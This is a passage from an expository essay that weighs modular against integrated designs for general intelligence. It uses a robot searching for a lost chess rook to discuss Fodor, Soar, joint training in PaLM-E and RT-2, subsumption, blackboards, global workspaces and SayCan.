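Critics doubt that even human perceptual systems are so isolated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people who see one flash accompanied by two beeps say they saw two flashes, and no single specialised system seems to handle both flashes and beeps. The evidence that beliefs and effort change what people see is less secure. In one study, people judged a target to be farther away when they threw a heavy ball at it than when they threw a light one, but the effect disappeared when experimenters in a follow-up explicitly asked for judgements based on appearance alone. This dispute matters less for the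 robot than Fodor's argument about thinking, because engineers decide how open or closed the robot's modules are.

### Why thinking needs open access

Suppose the robot reaches under the sofa and finds nothing. The rook had rolled out on the other side, and the robot stepped on it while crossing the room. The microphone picked up a crunch, but the speech system discards sounds that aren't speech. The walking controller corrected for a small bump under the left foot, but it outputs only motor commands. The robot keeps searching because neither system passed on its clue.

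An engineer could add one output for crunches and another for bumps. Next time, though, the clue might be toothmarks on a bishop, which suggest that the dog likes chessmen, or a visiting child having just left. Nobody can list in advance everything that might indicate where a chess piece is.

Fodor called belief *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows could in principle be relevant to anything else the person ought to believe. He took the idea from science, where he thought that "our botany constrains our astronomy" if only we could see how they connect. Pinker (2005) rejects Fodor's conclusions but illustrates the idea in *So How Does the Mind Work?*. If physicists revised their account of radioactive decay, the dates of cave paintings would change, which could change estimates of how old art is and perhaps even how someone defines it.

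Fodor also called belief *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on properties of the whole set of beliefs, such as how simple the set would be with the hypothesis added and how much else would have to change. The hypothesis that the robot trod on the rook explains the crunch, the bump and the bare floor together, while the hypothesis that a burglar took it would require a burglar, a way in and a reason to steal a rook. Comparing these explanations means considering many beliefs at once, and no single module in the robot has them all.

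The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the resulting argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Settling a belief is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An encapsulated system cannot carry out a process of that kind.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. So central systems are not modules.

Fodor's argument is hard to resist, according to the encyclopedia entry, which identifies only three possible replies. A critic could deny that thinking draws so widely on what a person knows, but Fodor needs only the claim that it does so to a fair degree. A critic could also deny that such wide access conflicts with encapsulation, but that comes close to a contradiction. The third reply is that modules need not be encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense, as some later defenders of modular minds hold, but this does not refute his claim about modules that are.

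The third option is the obvious one for the robot, because connected modules can already receive some information from outside. In that case, Fodor's argument doesn't prove that the robot must fail, but it does raise the difficult question of how the engineers could decide beforehand which information each module should get.

Fodor was pessimistic about answering this question. He proposed, half seriously, a law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. He returned to the problem in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), where he argued that thinking itself could not be modular and that computation as then understood could not explain it. *Yes, it does*, a critical reply, separates two difficulties that Fodor treats as one.

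One of Fodor's arguments is that the importance of a thought depends on the plan it belongs to. His example was the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. The thought has the same internal form in both cases, so he argued that a computer working only on the thought's form would miss the difference. This argument is not very convincing. Pinker replies that even the stupidest reasoning program would check the wind before sailing and skip the check before driving. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, go further and call Fodor's argument from context self-defeating.

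The other difficulty, relevance, is more serious for a modular robot. People are fairly good at finding the information that matters to a problem without searching through everything they know. Fodor thought that attempts to explain this with simpler methods raised the same problem again when choosing a method. For example, someone who can't decide whether to invest in potato futures might follow Jones's advice. But how good that advice is depends on who Jones is and what Jones knows about markets, so deciding whether to follow it also requires wide knowledge.

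Fodor made the same objection to specialised reasoning modules. Suppose the mind has a module for detecting cheats in social exchanges. Something must first recognise that an event is a social exchange and pass it to that module. He thought this took the same open-ended reasoning as before.

Engineers could build a router that sends each signal to whichever module needs it. In the case of the crushed rook, the router would have to connect the crunch with a footstep, and both with a game of chess, to send the sound to the right place. A simple router would miss the connection, and one that reliably made such connections would be doing much of the robot's thinking.

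### How much access is enough

Fodor's case depends heavily on how well people draw on everything they know when they reason. Pinker objects that Fodor's best examples come from science, where thousands of people worked for centuries, pooled their results and corrected each other's mistakes. Someone making a common-sense guess works alone and has only a few seconds. Pinker notes that during the dot-com bubble, people chose investments by listening to their brothers-in-law or to confident strangers on the telephone.

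Other critics had similar doubts. Dietrich and Fields say that Fodor's theory is committed to ideal rationality. In *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentator on the first book remarked that Fodor credited his own belief system with an integrity "that I cannot attribute to my own".

These objections lower the standard for the robot. If general intelligence means roughly human ability, the robot can overlook the crunch, as plenty of people would, and still qualify. It has to make enough of the right connections often enough. Pinker doesn't say how many that is, but a robot limited to the connections its engineers had listed would probably fall well short of an ordinary person.

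The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a system can have unlimited access to a database and still consult only part of it each time. The time needed to search everything is therefore no reason to rule out a store of information that all the modules share, though the robot would still need some way to pick the relevant part.

Pinker thinks the routing problem is easier than Fodor supposed. Experiments in the 1940s showed that people automatically see certain patterns of moving dots as agents trying to help or hurt each other, so fairly simple cues may be enough to start the right kind of reasoning. He also says his own theory never involved sealed modules, because one subsystem's output can be another's input.

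He also gives a more technical answer, based on constraint networks. Each unit in such a network stands for something that might be true, and its connections raise confidence in units that fit with it and lower confidence in units that conflict with it. Each unit responds only to the units it is connected to, so no part of the network has to survey all the beliefs at once, yet the whole network tends to settle into a consistent set of conclusions. In the robot, the crunch and the bump would both add support to "the robot trod on the rook", which would in turn reduce support for "the dog has it".

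Pinker admits that the models of his time had many shortcomings, and a network like this can't use information that never reaches it. If the speech system has already discarded the crunch, the network can't weigh it with the other evidence.

Language models are a more recent challenge to Fodor's pessimism about computers. When asked where a lost chess piece might be, a language model can suggest dogs, children and vacuum cleaners, although nobody wrote a rule connecting them with chess. This suggests that a computer can find relevant information across many fields. But a language model learns about all these subjects in a single network, so its success doesn't show whether separate modules could do the same through narrow interfaces.

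Engineers could test this version of the objection, which says that the modules can influence one another but only through an interface that carries too little information. They would look for failures in which one module had the necessary information and another never received it. Then they would widen the interface, leave the modules unchanged, and try errands that nobody had planned for. A large improvement would mean that the interface had been limiting the robot. If each new errand still required another new signal, that would support Fodor's suspicion that nobody can specify the relevant information beforehand.

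### Acting together without learning together

In the forum exchange about driverless cars, the objector argued that modules could cooperate well on an errand without learning anything from each other. The objector saw no way for a driving module to make a conversation module easier to build.

The proposal to add a supervisory module doesn't answer this complaint. A supervisor can decide whether the driving module or the conversation module should run, but it doesn't help either of them learn. One commenter then described the human brain as a fish brain with many modules haphazardly attached, and another replied that evolution and human engineers work differently.

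The example suits the objector because driving and conversation have little in common, but other pairs of skills look more promising. If the owner points and says "that's a rook", the speech system produces a label, and a recogniser built to accept corrections could learn from it. Whether one skill helps another depends on the pair and on whether the modules can still change.

Voss's argument here is stronger than his argument about incompatible formats. He observes that narrow systems usually contain hard-coded logic, parameters and training data that people prepared beforehand, which don't suit a machine that has to adapt as it operates. He also claims that memory and transfer can't just be "bolted on".

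The retrieval mechanism attached to GPT-3 is a partial counterexample, since it gave an already trained model something like a memory. But looking up a stored fact is different from acquiring a skill. For example, the robot could record that its owner calls the rook a castle without getting any better at telling rooks from bishops.

A module that is sealed off from other modules while it runs may still learn over a longer period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Müller-Lyer illusion affects adults in Western cultures more than adults elsewhere, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. One explanation, from a reader's letter in the London Review of Books, is that people who grow up among right-angled corners tend to see the figures as three-dimensional. If so, years of experience shape the visual system, even though the illusion persists after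 a person measures the lines.

This evidence suggests that the illusion varies with culture during a stage of childhood, but it doesn't show that an adult's visual system can still change or that one module trained another. Cog is a better example of one module training another, because its vision system supplied the position estimates that its hearing system learned from.

So connected modules can sometimes learn from one another. They can't if all their settings are frozen, as they probably would be in most finished products delivered by five separate teams. If some modules keep learning from the others' outputs, the question is how much they gain.

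Researchers could help settle this objection by teaching one robot chess, draughts and then a new card game, teaching an otherwise identical robot only the card game, and counting how many rounds each needed to learn it. They would run the comparison once with connected modules and once with jointly trained parts, using the same amount of data. If the earlier games reduced the practice needed only under joint training, the objection would still hold as a claim about learning, even if the connected robot could fetch the rook without trouble.

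## The view that general intelligence must be integrated from the start

People who hold this view believe that connecting finished modules is not enough, even if a converter or a language model would let the robot's five modules affect one another. They think a general intelligence needs shared ways of remembering, learning and directing attention, and that its designers have to build or train the parts around these shared processes. Voss makes the same point in saying that nobody can bolt on memory and transfer.

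### Newell's complaint about psychology

An early argument for integration was about theories of the mind, not machines. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, commented on the papers at a symposium of experimental psychologists. He admired the papers but couldn't fit them together. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as people's good recall of the last items on a list, and 24 either-or questions behind the experiments, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. He doubted that another thirty years of similar work would add up to a science of the mind.

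Newell thought part of the trouble was that one person can do the same task by very different methods, so a result may depend on which method the subjects happened to use. Psychologists had described many of the mind's basic operations but not its control structure, which determines which operation runs when. Newell called this structure "the glue" and compared the problem to learning a programming language. Someone may know that Fortran can add numbers, take sines and store results, but they can't work out which tasks a program could do unless they also know the rules for ordering and repeating these steps. A list of what the robot's five modules can do likewise leaves out what determines which module runs when.

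One of his remedies was to build a single program that could do many different experimental tasks. The program would have to take in the instructions for each task and carry them out. He suggested a standard intelligence test as a possible target. This is fairly close to asking for a general intelligence.

The complaint doesn't fully apply to robots, because theories can fail to fit together even when the things they describe work well together. Newell thought AI was in better shape than psychology, because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more. Herbert Simon, his long-time collaborator, thought a general theory could grow out of separate programs that each simulated one kind of thinking.

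Newell set out his full alternative in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), which argued that the mind is a single system and that one set of mechanisms should account for all of it. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, explain his reasoning with a jigsaw analogy. Each discipline produces small theories, which Newell called microtheories, without having to make them fit other theories. Each theory divides its part of the picture into pieces in its own way, even where it overlaps with another, so nobody knows whether the pieces will form a whole.

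The five teams behind the robot may have divided up a living room in different ways. The recogniser divides it into objects and the planner divides it into places where the robot can and can't walk. Neither has any way to represent the space under the sofa, which the robot can reach into but can't enter.

### One working memory

Around 1980 Newell and two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, began building a program called Soar to test the idea. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes to which people add knowledge about particular tasks.

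Soar has a central working memory that holds current perceptions, goals and intermediate results. Soar stores its skills as if-then rules, and all the rules whose "if" part matches the working memory fire at once. These rules can propose an action or mark one action as preferable to another. A fixed procedure then picks one action, which changes the working memory, and the cycle starts again.

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, gives an example that a reader can try. Imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when you last saw that person's sister. A Soar program does it roughly like this:

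1. Rules for understanding language turn the first instruction into a command to imagine the word.
2. A visual system forms the image, rotates it when told to, and recognises the result as "MOM".
3. Rules look up the meaning of "MOM" in a store of facts, and then look up the mother's sister.
4. Rules search a store of past experiences for the most recent meeting with this aunt.

Each step leaves its result in working memory, where the rules for the next step can use it. Someone has to supply the rules, but rotating images and remembering relatives don't need a special connection between them.

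With the crushed rook, a Soar robot could put the crunch and the bump into working memory, where its rules about searching could use them. Like Pinker's constraint network, Soar can't use a clue that never reaches it, and it would also need a rule connecting crunches with missing objects. Soar also has only a rough way to find what is relevant, which was the problem Fodor raised. It favours facts used recently or often, and facts linked to what is already in working memory. Links like these make someone in a canoe more likely to think of a river bank than a financial one.

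### Learning from being stuck

The argument also draws on Soar's way of learning, which doesn't depend on the subject. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches what its designers call an impasse and automatically creates a goal of finding the missing knowledge. Lehman and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a baseball pitcher choosing between a curve ball and a fast ball.

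Both pitches seem possible and no rule favours either, so the model searches its memory, copying one feature of the situation at a time into the search. After it copies in that the batter is left-handed and the day is windy, it retrieves an earlier game in which a fast ball led to a home run under those conditions, so it selects the curve.

Soar then traces which facts led to the decision and stores them as a new rule: if both pitches are possible, the batter is left-handed and it is windy, prefer the curve. The next time this situation arises, the rule applies immediately, so the model doesn't have to search. Soar's designers call this process chunking. It can produce bad rules. One home run is weak evidence against fast balls, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may be too general.

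The same process works for an errand. If the robot has no rule that directly carries out "fetch", it reaches an impasse and breaks the job into smaller ones, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Chunking can then store what worked. In the robot with five separate modules, no module would have a record of how the whole errand succeeded unless engineers added one, even if each module had its own way of learning.

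Chunking is more limited than the phrase "one learning mechanism" suggests, because it mainly recombines what the system already knows. A robot that knew nothing about the owner's new card game would first need another source of information. One Soar program learned new procedures from instructions in ordinary language, which is a more promising model for the card game.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers combined separately developed parts. NL-Soar, a model of how people understand and produce language, was first built to work alone. Another team then used it in a model of the NASA official who coordinates a Space Shuttle launch, who has to listen and talk while doing other things. The combined model couldn't ignore speech for long, because the sounds fade from memory, and it had to work out the meaning word by word. Having to do other things at the same time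 permanently changed NL-Soar's structure.

This supports the idea that a part built in isolation won't fit into a whole mind. But reusing NL-Soar also saved the launch team a lot of work, which is evidence that separately developed parts can be combined if they share an architecture and someone can still revise them. The five teams that delivered the humanoid's modules didn't share an architecture and may not be available to revise them.

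### Functions that run through the whole system

Thórisson and Nivel make a different argument for integration in *Holistic Intelligence*, a 2009 AGI conference paper. They argue that some abilities don't belong in any one module because they affect nearly everything a mind does. They call these abilities transversal, and their examples are attention, learning and a sense of time.

Their illustration is a household robot that can wash dishes, do laundry, cook and play with the cat. It may be good at all of these jobs and still be dangerous, because the cat can jump into the washing machine or a child can push a screwdriver into an electrical socket. To connect such a robot's separate skills, they write, somebody would have to invent "superglue software" that could:

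- bind the separate sets of skills together;
- move smoothly from one task to another;
- learn new combinations of actions and perceptions from different sets of skills;
- notice things that nobody specified in advance, and quickly guess what they are and what they imply;
- control attention, both to the surroundings and to the robot's own internal state;
- understand and manage the passing of time while doing all this.

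These functions describe the "work in the middle" in more detail. Thórisson and Nivel conclude that designers must plan for them from the start.

Suppose the humanoid is reaching under the sofa when its camera detects the child with the screwdriver. A supervisor program could interrupt the errand and send the robot to the child, but the emergency should also change how each module works. The recogniser should focus on the child's hand and ignore the chessboard, and the walking controller should use a rougher gait to save time. If the planner normally takes ten seconds to find the best path and the child will reach the socket in three, the planner has to produce a worse path sooner. The supervisor can't make it do so if the planner was built to produce nothing until it has finished.

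Engineers could add a second, cruder planner for emergencies, and similar additions might fix the other modules. Each addition is easy enough once somebody has thought of the problem, but every new module would need its own set, and the engineers would have to foresee which kinds of urgency mattered.

According to Thórisson and Nivel, having a sense of time takes more than a clock. A person who needs to reach the bank before it closes so they can pay the babysitter knows what the deadline is for, and can therefore decide what to do if the bank is already shut. A module that receives only a time limit can't make that decision.

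Some proponents of this view also say that a general intelligence must learn from patterns of interaction between its components, wherever in the system they occur. They want the system to create processes when it needs them and remove them when it doesn't, instead of relying on fixed components.

Their paper is two pages long and contains no experiment. They predict that the effort of integration will overwhelm builders. Their main evidence is that computer networks and large desktop programs are hard to design, but engineers have kept building larger ones. They also make the same criticism of almost every robot architecture proposed by then, including systems of if-then rules like Soar's and Brooks's layered behaviours, which implies that Soar isn't integrated enough.

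### Training every part together

The machine-learning version of this view relies less on planning by designers and more on joint training.

Suppose a recogniser with adjustable settings $\theta$ turns an image into a description $f$, and a planner turns the description into a plan $g$. Let $L$ be a number that measures how bad the plan is. The chain rule from calculus gives the effect of the recogniser's settings on the final error:

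$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

The three factors are how much the error depends on the plan, how much the plan depends on the description, and how much the description depends on the settings. Training repeatedly adjusts the settings slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In this way, a recogniser can use mistakes made later in the chain to learn to tell rooks from bishops. If its settings are frozen, it cannot learn from those mistakes.

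When several tasks train the same recogniser, its settings change by the sum of the adjustments for each task. Joint training can therefore produce transfer, in which practice at one task helps with another. For example, telling rooks from bishops and telling mugs from bowls may both require sensitivity to outlines.

In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of transfer in robots. PaLM-E is a language model that also takes images as input. An image encoder turns each picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers in the same form the model uses for words, so pictures can appear in the middle of a sentence. The model then writes a plan in words, and separate controllers carry out the steps.

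Driess and colleagues tested how well a model could plan for a simulated robot that had to grasp and stack objects, with only 320 training examples for each of two planning tasks. They compared a version trained on this robot's data alone with one also trained on other robots' data and a large collection of images and text from the internet. Only 8.9% of the full training mixture came from robots.

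| Image encoder and training data | First task solved | Second task solved |
|---|---|---|
| General encoder, this robot's data only | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| General encoder, full mixture | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Encoder that divides the scene into objects, no large-scale data | 82.5% | 76.2% |

Training on the full mixture more than doubled the success rate, although most of the data had nothing to do with stacking objects. A set of finished modules couldn't produce this gain. But in the last row of the table, an encoder with a suitable built-in structure did slightly better still without the internet data, so good design, like broad training, made up for a shortage of examples.

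*RT-2* (2023) added the robot's movements to the same training. Its developers at Google DeepMind wrote movements as text so that one network, called a vision-language-action model, could take in images and an instruction and output commands to the robot. The developers reported that training on web and robot data together made the robot significantly better at handling new situations. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence extended the approach with π0.5, a model it trained on data from several kinds of robot as well as the web, and tested in homes that were not in the training data.

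The broadest AI systems of 2026 are also built around large, jointly trained models that handle text, images and code in one network. This is probably the best evidence for the integrated view, because nobody has built a comparably broad system purely from narrow ones. However, companies have put far more money and data into large models than into combining narrow systems, and their products often use separate tools such as search engines. The success of large models makes integration look like the most practical route so far, but it doesn't rule out others.

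### Interference, forgetting and cost

Joint training can help because tasks share settings, but it can also do harm for the same reason. If two tasks need opposite changes to a shared setting, improving one makes the other worse. In a kitchen test of PaLM-E, Driess and colleagues compared training with the language model's settings frozen to training in which everything could change. Letting everything change raised the score for judging whether an action was possible from 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but lowered the score for detecting whether a previous action had failed from 0.91 to 0.77.

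New training can also erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The smallest PaLM-E model lost 87.3% of its performance at generating language when it trained on images and robot tasks, while the largest lost only 3.9%. Freezing the language model prevents this kind of forgetting, since its settings can't change, but the smallest model's score on a standard test of answering questions about pictures then fell from 76.2 to 70.3.

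Increasing the model's size therefore seems to solve much of the problem, but the increase was large. The largest PaLM-E model, which avoided most of the forgetting, had 562 billion adjustable settings, about 47 times as many as the smallest, which had 12 billion. At the smaller size, a version tuned for a single task beat the generalist on all three image tests that Driess and colleagues reported. The largest generalist beat every specialist on one of those tests. A company that needed a robot for only one job could reasonably prefer the small specialist.

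Running a huge model every time the robot adjusted its balance would also be wasteful. PaLM-E relies on separate, smaller systems for fast control. In a test with a real robot, the model produced one instruction per second, and another program turned the instructions into five movements per second. Repairs would also be harder, because retraining a shared network to fix its chess might change how the robot walks, so somebody would have to test everything again.

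### How much has to be integrated, and how early

PaLM-E is good evidence for joint training but poor evidence for integration "from the start", because Google trained the language model on text and the image encoder on classifying pictures before combining them. In the stacking experiment, the language model stayed frozen while error signals passed through it to the image encoder, which learned to produce vectors that the language model could use.

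So joining two separately trained systems could produce transfer, as long as one could still learn from the other's errors. This gives some hope to people who want to combine existing modules. Combining the humanoid's five would be harder, because error signals can't pass through a chess engine with hand-written rules, and because PaLM-E's language model was already broad before the researchers added anything.

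Soar raises a similar doubt about how much integration is necessary, because it has distinct modules. Laird describes separate memories for skills, facts and experiences, along with systems for vision and movement. Chunking was the only learning mechanism built into the architecture in 1996, but by 2022 Soar also learned from rewards and automatically recorded its experiences. Jointly trained networks can have modules too, since some develop specialised parts during training.

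Soar's defenders can reply that its modules have different boundaries from the robot's. Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that in both architectures the modules run independently and share data almost entirely through working memory. Neither has a separate module for planning or for language in general, because those abilities come from many cycles of the same basic process. When Soar learns a card game, someone adds knowledge about the game or the system acquires it, and the modules don't change, whereas the humanoid needs a 501st module for the game.

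This seems a more useful distinction than the one between systems with modules and systems without them. But it doesn't show that a shared architecture is enough. Researchers have worked on Soar for more than forty years, and most of the programs they have built with it solve puzzles or toy problems. The division by function has also been hard to maintain. Laird notes that many programs built on ACT-R add modules for a particular task, such as extra storage for processing language, because ACT-R's own working memory is limited.

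## How separate systems can be made to influence one another

Engineers have made separately built systems influence one another since at least the 1970s. Their methods differ widely in what passes between the modules and in what decides which module controls the body. Only some methods let one module learn anything from another. The errand under the sofa is a useful test because a method that works for finding the chess piece may be useless for answering the question about the game.

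### Through the body and the room

In the late 1980s Brooks's group at MIT built a mobile robot that collected empty soda cans from offices. More than 40 small programs, called behaviours, ran on 24 simple processors, and no central program directed them. When the robot's sensors detected something shaped like a can, one behaviour drove the wheels towards it. The arm's program monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning, because a stationary robot was usually in front of a can. It did this without receiving any message from the behaviour that drove the wheels.

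The only information the arm received from the wheels was that they had stopped. Each behaviour had a built-in condition for acting, and none of them learned from the others. This works as long as the wheels stop only when there is a can to pick up. If the robot stopped because a door was shut, the arm would reach for a can that wasn't there.

A humanoid built like this could wander until its recogniser detected a chessman, then stop and pick it up, and it might eventually find the missing piece that way. The room would even serve as a memory for the rest of the errand, since the board on the table shows which square is empty and the recogniser can check it at any time. But stopping the legs doesn't send the chess engine what the recogniser detected on the board, so somebody has to add a signal that does.

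### Layers that override one another

The soda-can robot grew out of a more explicit scheme in Brooks (1986), *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. Brooks objected to the usual division of a robot's software into stages for sensing, mapping, planning and movement. Information has to pass through every stage, so the robot can't run until all of them exist, and changing one may force changes in its neighbours. He divided the software by behaviour instead. The bottom layer only kept the robot from touching things, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places that looked reachable. His list of future layers went as far as reasoning about how objects behave.

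In the scheme Brooks called subsumption, the builders get the bottom layer working and then never alter it. A higher layer can read the data inside a lower one and replace some of it, while the lower layer goes on running as before. The layers exchange small messages and share no memory. A new message overwrites an old one even if the old one hasn't been read, so messages often get lost.

Brooks's bottom layer is another counterexample to "cannot", since it reads only its own inputs but a higher layer can change them.

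In robotics, arbitration is the process that determines which module controls the body when several send it commands. In subsumption, engineers set most of the priorities when they wire the layers together, and the robot doesn't change them later.

One module on Brooks's robot steered by adding up imaginary forces. Each point that the sonar detected pushed the robot away, with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and the desired heading pulled it forward. On the humanoid, a layer for fetching things could supply a heading towards the sofa and leave the avoidance layer to steer around a footstool on the way. But the sofa would also push the robot away, sixteen times as hard at a quarter of a metre as at one metre, so the robot might never get an arm underneath. The fetching layer would have to suppress the avoidance layer near the sofa, and then nothing would stop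 the arm from hitting a cat asleep there.

Overriding works well when two modules produce the same kind of output, such as two directions to walk in. With overriding, the robot would also still avoid the furniture if the fetching layer crashed. But the recogniser and the chess engine produce different kinds of output, and the errand needs both combined. Many later robots kept fast reactive layers for movement and put slower planning software on top, with a program in between that switched sets of skills on and off.

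Brooks also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that when an interface becomes nearly as complex as the parts it connects, the designer should rethink either the interface or the division into parts. By that rule, if a robot needs a huge language model to connect five small modules, its designer should reconsider either the language model or the choice of modules.

### Blackboards

A blackboard is a shared store that every module can read and write. The classic example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. It had separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and grammar. Each program monitored the blackboard for entries it could use. When a likely syllable appeared, one program might add a guess about the word, and another might use that guess to revise a doubtful syllable next to it. A scheduler chose which program to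 run next.

When modules communicate through a shared blackboard, the teams building them only have to agree on a format for the entries and don't have to design any module to work with a specific other one. Connecting every pair of twenty modules directly takes 190 connections, while connecting each module to a blackboard takes twenty.

On the humanoid, the speech system could post the owner's request, the recogniser could post the position with the empty square, and the chess engine could post its two scores. The crunch from the microphone and the bump from the left foot could appear side by side, even though the people who designed those sensors never considered the two signals together.

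As with Soar's working memory, modules still have to post the clues on the blackboard, and some module has to connect them. If every module posted everything just in case, the scheduler would have to choose among thousands of entries, and Fodor's problem of relevance would recur there. A plain blackboard also leaves the modules unchanged, so the robot would be no better at its next search.

### The global workspace

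A global workspace is a shared data store, or blackboard, with room for only a few items. Modules compete to write to it, and all of them receive whatever is written there. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s as a theory of human consciousness, but an engineer can use the mechanism without taking a view on consciousness. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* describes attention as the policy for admitting information to the workspace, and working memory as the ability to keep it there and work on it.

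LIDA, a model of the mind that Stan Franklin and colleagues at the University of Memphis based partly on this theory, repeats a cycle about ten times a second. If LIDA controlled the humanoid during the search under the sofa, a cycle might go like this:

1. Detectors pick out features of what the robot sees, hears and touches. These features cue memories, and the program combines everything into a model of the current situation: bare floor under the sofa, a crunch a minute ago, a bump under the left foot.
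2. Small programs each select part of this model and submit it to the workspace. One might submit the bare floor, and another the crunch and the bump together.
3. The strongest candidate wins, and the workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the system.
4. The memories store whatever is new in the broadcast. Possible actions that fit it then compete, and the program selects one, such as looking at the sole of the left foot.

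LIDA's design lets its parts learn from one another, because something that one part detects can update the memories that other parts use. It also suits interruptions, since a child with a screwdriver would presumably beat any chess piece in the competition for the robot's attention. But the result depends on how the program measures strength. Somebody also has to write or train the small program that pairs a crunch with a bump. LIDA's predecessor had a much narrower job, assigning US Navy sailors to new posts, which the Navy employed nearly 300 people to do. The Navy accepted the program after former members of that staff had tested it. This is good evidence that the design can run an office task, but not that it can run a robot.

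Engineers can also train the access to the workspace instead of programming it. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, gave neural networks a workspace made of a few slots, each of which holds a list of numbers. At every step the network computes a score $s_{jk}$ for how well module $k$ matches slot $j$, and turns the scores into weights:

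$$a_{jk} = \frac{e^{s_{jk}}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{ji}}}$$

The slot's new content is roughly an average of what the modules offer, weighted by $a_{jk}$. If three modules score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a stricter version, only the highest-scoring modules can write. Every module then reads from the slots through similar matching and updates its own state. Training can pass corrections back through all these calculations, so the modules learn both what to send and how to use what they receive.

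The size of the workspace mattered a lot. In one test, the network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls. Goyal and colleagues measured how well it told the balls apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about chance.

| Connection between modules | Score |
|---|---|
| Pair by pair, no workspace | 0.276 |
| Workspace with 2 slots | 0.154 |
| Workspace with 4 slots | 0.487 |
| Workspace with 5 slots | 0.915 |
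| Workspace with 8 slots | 0.891 |
| Workspace with 10 slots | 0.351 |

A workspace can be too small or too large to help. The best sizes here are probably related to the number of balls, and nobody knows the right size for housework. The gains on other tasks were sometimes tiny. When tracking a hidden object through a video, the best workspace version was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary network.

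An experiment with Atari games more directly addresses the complaint that modules can't help each other learn. Goyal and colleagues trained a network on one game and then on another, for 36 pairs of games. Compared with training without a workspace, the median score with one was 13% higher on the earlier game and 11% higher on the later one. They attribute this to more transfer and less interference.

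Their modules were small parts of one network that trained together, so the results are weak evidence about combining five finished products. They themselves argue that modules need a common language, and that training them together should produce one. But one of their examples would apply to the humanoid almost unchanged. A car hits something with an unfamiliar thud. No module can identify the sound, but a signal that means only "something new" could still interrupt the normal driving routine. Such a signal might be enough for the crushed rook, since the robot would only have to stop and look down.

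### Language as a common format

A module that wasn't trained with a workspace can't use the numbers in it, but many AI systems can already read or write English. In *Socratic Models* (2022), Zeng, Attarian and colleagues used English to connect trained models without training them further. Tomašev and colleagues want a patchwork of agents to share communication standards for much the same purpose.

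To caption a photograph, a vision model picks the most likely places and objects from long lists, along with a rough count of the people. A script written by the researchers inserts these words into a template, and a language model continues the text with several possible captions. The vision model then compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best match. The models exchange only text, and neither learns from the other, while the script controls which model runs next.

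The same method can turn a long video from a wearable camera into a written log of events, which a language model can then use to answer questions such as why the wearer went to the front porch. The humanoid could keep a similar log. If it recorded a crunch underfoot near the table, a language model could find that entry after the search failed, even though no engineer had programmed a link between crunches and chess.

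On 100 test photographs, the joined models scored 44.5 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote. The best earlier method that needed no training on the task scored 18.0, but a system fine-tuned on such captions scored 152.4. Part of this gap was due to style, because adding three sample captions to the prompt raised the joined models' score to 76.3.

Another part was lost detail, because the vision model often failed to pass on the colour of a shirt, somebody's expression or how objects stood in relation to each other. A language model can't recover details missing from the description, although it may fill the gap with a fluent guess, as the split-brain patient did about the shovel. The description "rook, under the sofa" is enough for the robot to start a search, but it lacks the detail the arm needs to grip the piece.

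Luthra's *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) proposes a richer common format, in which specialist systems for sound, images and text would translate their outputs into lists of numbers with shared meanings. A routing program would choose which specialists to run, and later modules could send expectations back to earlier ones. For example, if a later module inferred that the robot had probably stepped on the rook, it could set the recogniser to look for white splinters instead of whole chess pieces.

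Luthra expects that people could plug in a new module without retraining the entire network. That is plausible only if the new module already uses the shared format. CLIP, one of the paper's examples of such a format, learned to match images and text by training two parts together. Luthra's experiment also used only a single language model, so nobody has yet shown that the full design works with separate systems.

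### SayCan

A language model can easily suggest actions that a robot can't perform. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, the model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system that dealt with this problem by multiplying two numbers.

Each of the robot's skills has a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". A language model scores how likely that description is as the next step in carrying out the request. A separately trained value function estimates from the robot's current observations how likely the skill is to succeed. The robot multiplies the two scores, performs the skill with the highest result, adds its description to the language model's input, and scores all the skills again until "done" scores highest.

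With invented numbers, the start of the errand might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the rook | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Go to the sofa | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

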